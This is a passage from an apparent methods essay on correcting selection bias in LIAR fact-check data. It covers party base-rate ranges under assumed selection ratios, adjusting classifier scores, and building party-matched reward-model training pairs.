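With true-or-false labels, the builder divides the odds of falsehood among checked claims by each assumed selection ratio. The next table shows the results for the LIAR counts above. Its base rates cover only statements that would be rated simply true or false.

| Assumed selection ratio | Republican base rate | Democratic base rate |
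|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 44% |
| 2 | 45% | 28% |
| 4 | 29% | 16% |
| 8 | 17% | 9% |

If the selection ratio could be anything from 2 to 8 for each party, the Republican base rate is between 17 and 45 percent and the Democratic one is between 9 and 28 percent. These ranges overlap, so the data don't show which party is more truthful. The builder can also report that the parties would be equally truthful if the Republican selection ratio were about 2.05 times the Democratic one. Readers can judge whether a difference that large is plausible.

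A dataset builder can apply the same range to a classifier's scores. If selection depended only on whether a claim was true, correcting for prior shift means dividing the odds that the claim is false by the selection ratio. A score of 90 percent becomes 82 percent with a ratio of 2 and 53 percent with a ratio of 8, so the claim is probably false either way. A score of 80 percent becomes 67 or 33 percent, so the verdict depends on the assumed ratio and a person should review the claim.

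### Matching the remedy to the use

A newsroom or platform that sorts claims already flagged as suspicious needs to correct its training data the least, because its queue is selected in much the same way as the corpus. Weighting the data to resemble ordinary speech would make the classifier worse at sorting these claims. The builder should leave out speaker records, run the party swap, compare errors by party, and test on a recent month of the queue. A log of flagged claims, including those that staff dropped, would be better training data than published fact-checks alone.

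Balancing the dataset and deleting names are not enough to prepare a system to judge arbitrary statements, because neither adds the dull, accurate statements missing from the corpus. The builder needs random or exhaustive samples of statements, at least for testing, and a system that looks up evidence instead of judging from the wording. Until such samples exist, the builder should report a range with any probability the system gives.

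A reward model only has to rank one answer above another, so the builder doesn't have to decide which party is more honest. Each training pair can match a true claim with a false one from the same party, and from the same speaker on the same topic where possible. The speaker's party is then the same for both claims, so it can't predict which one ranks higher. The builder should also match the politicians named in the claims, since false claims name Democrats more often than true ones do. It is best to leave out Half True claims, because their order within a pair would often depend on which fact-checker rated them. Matching would use up much of the data, and no published trial seems to have tested whether it reduces a reward model's political lean.
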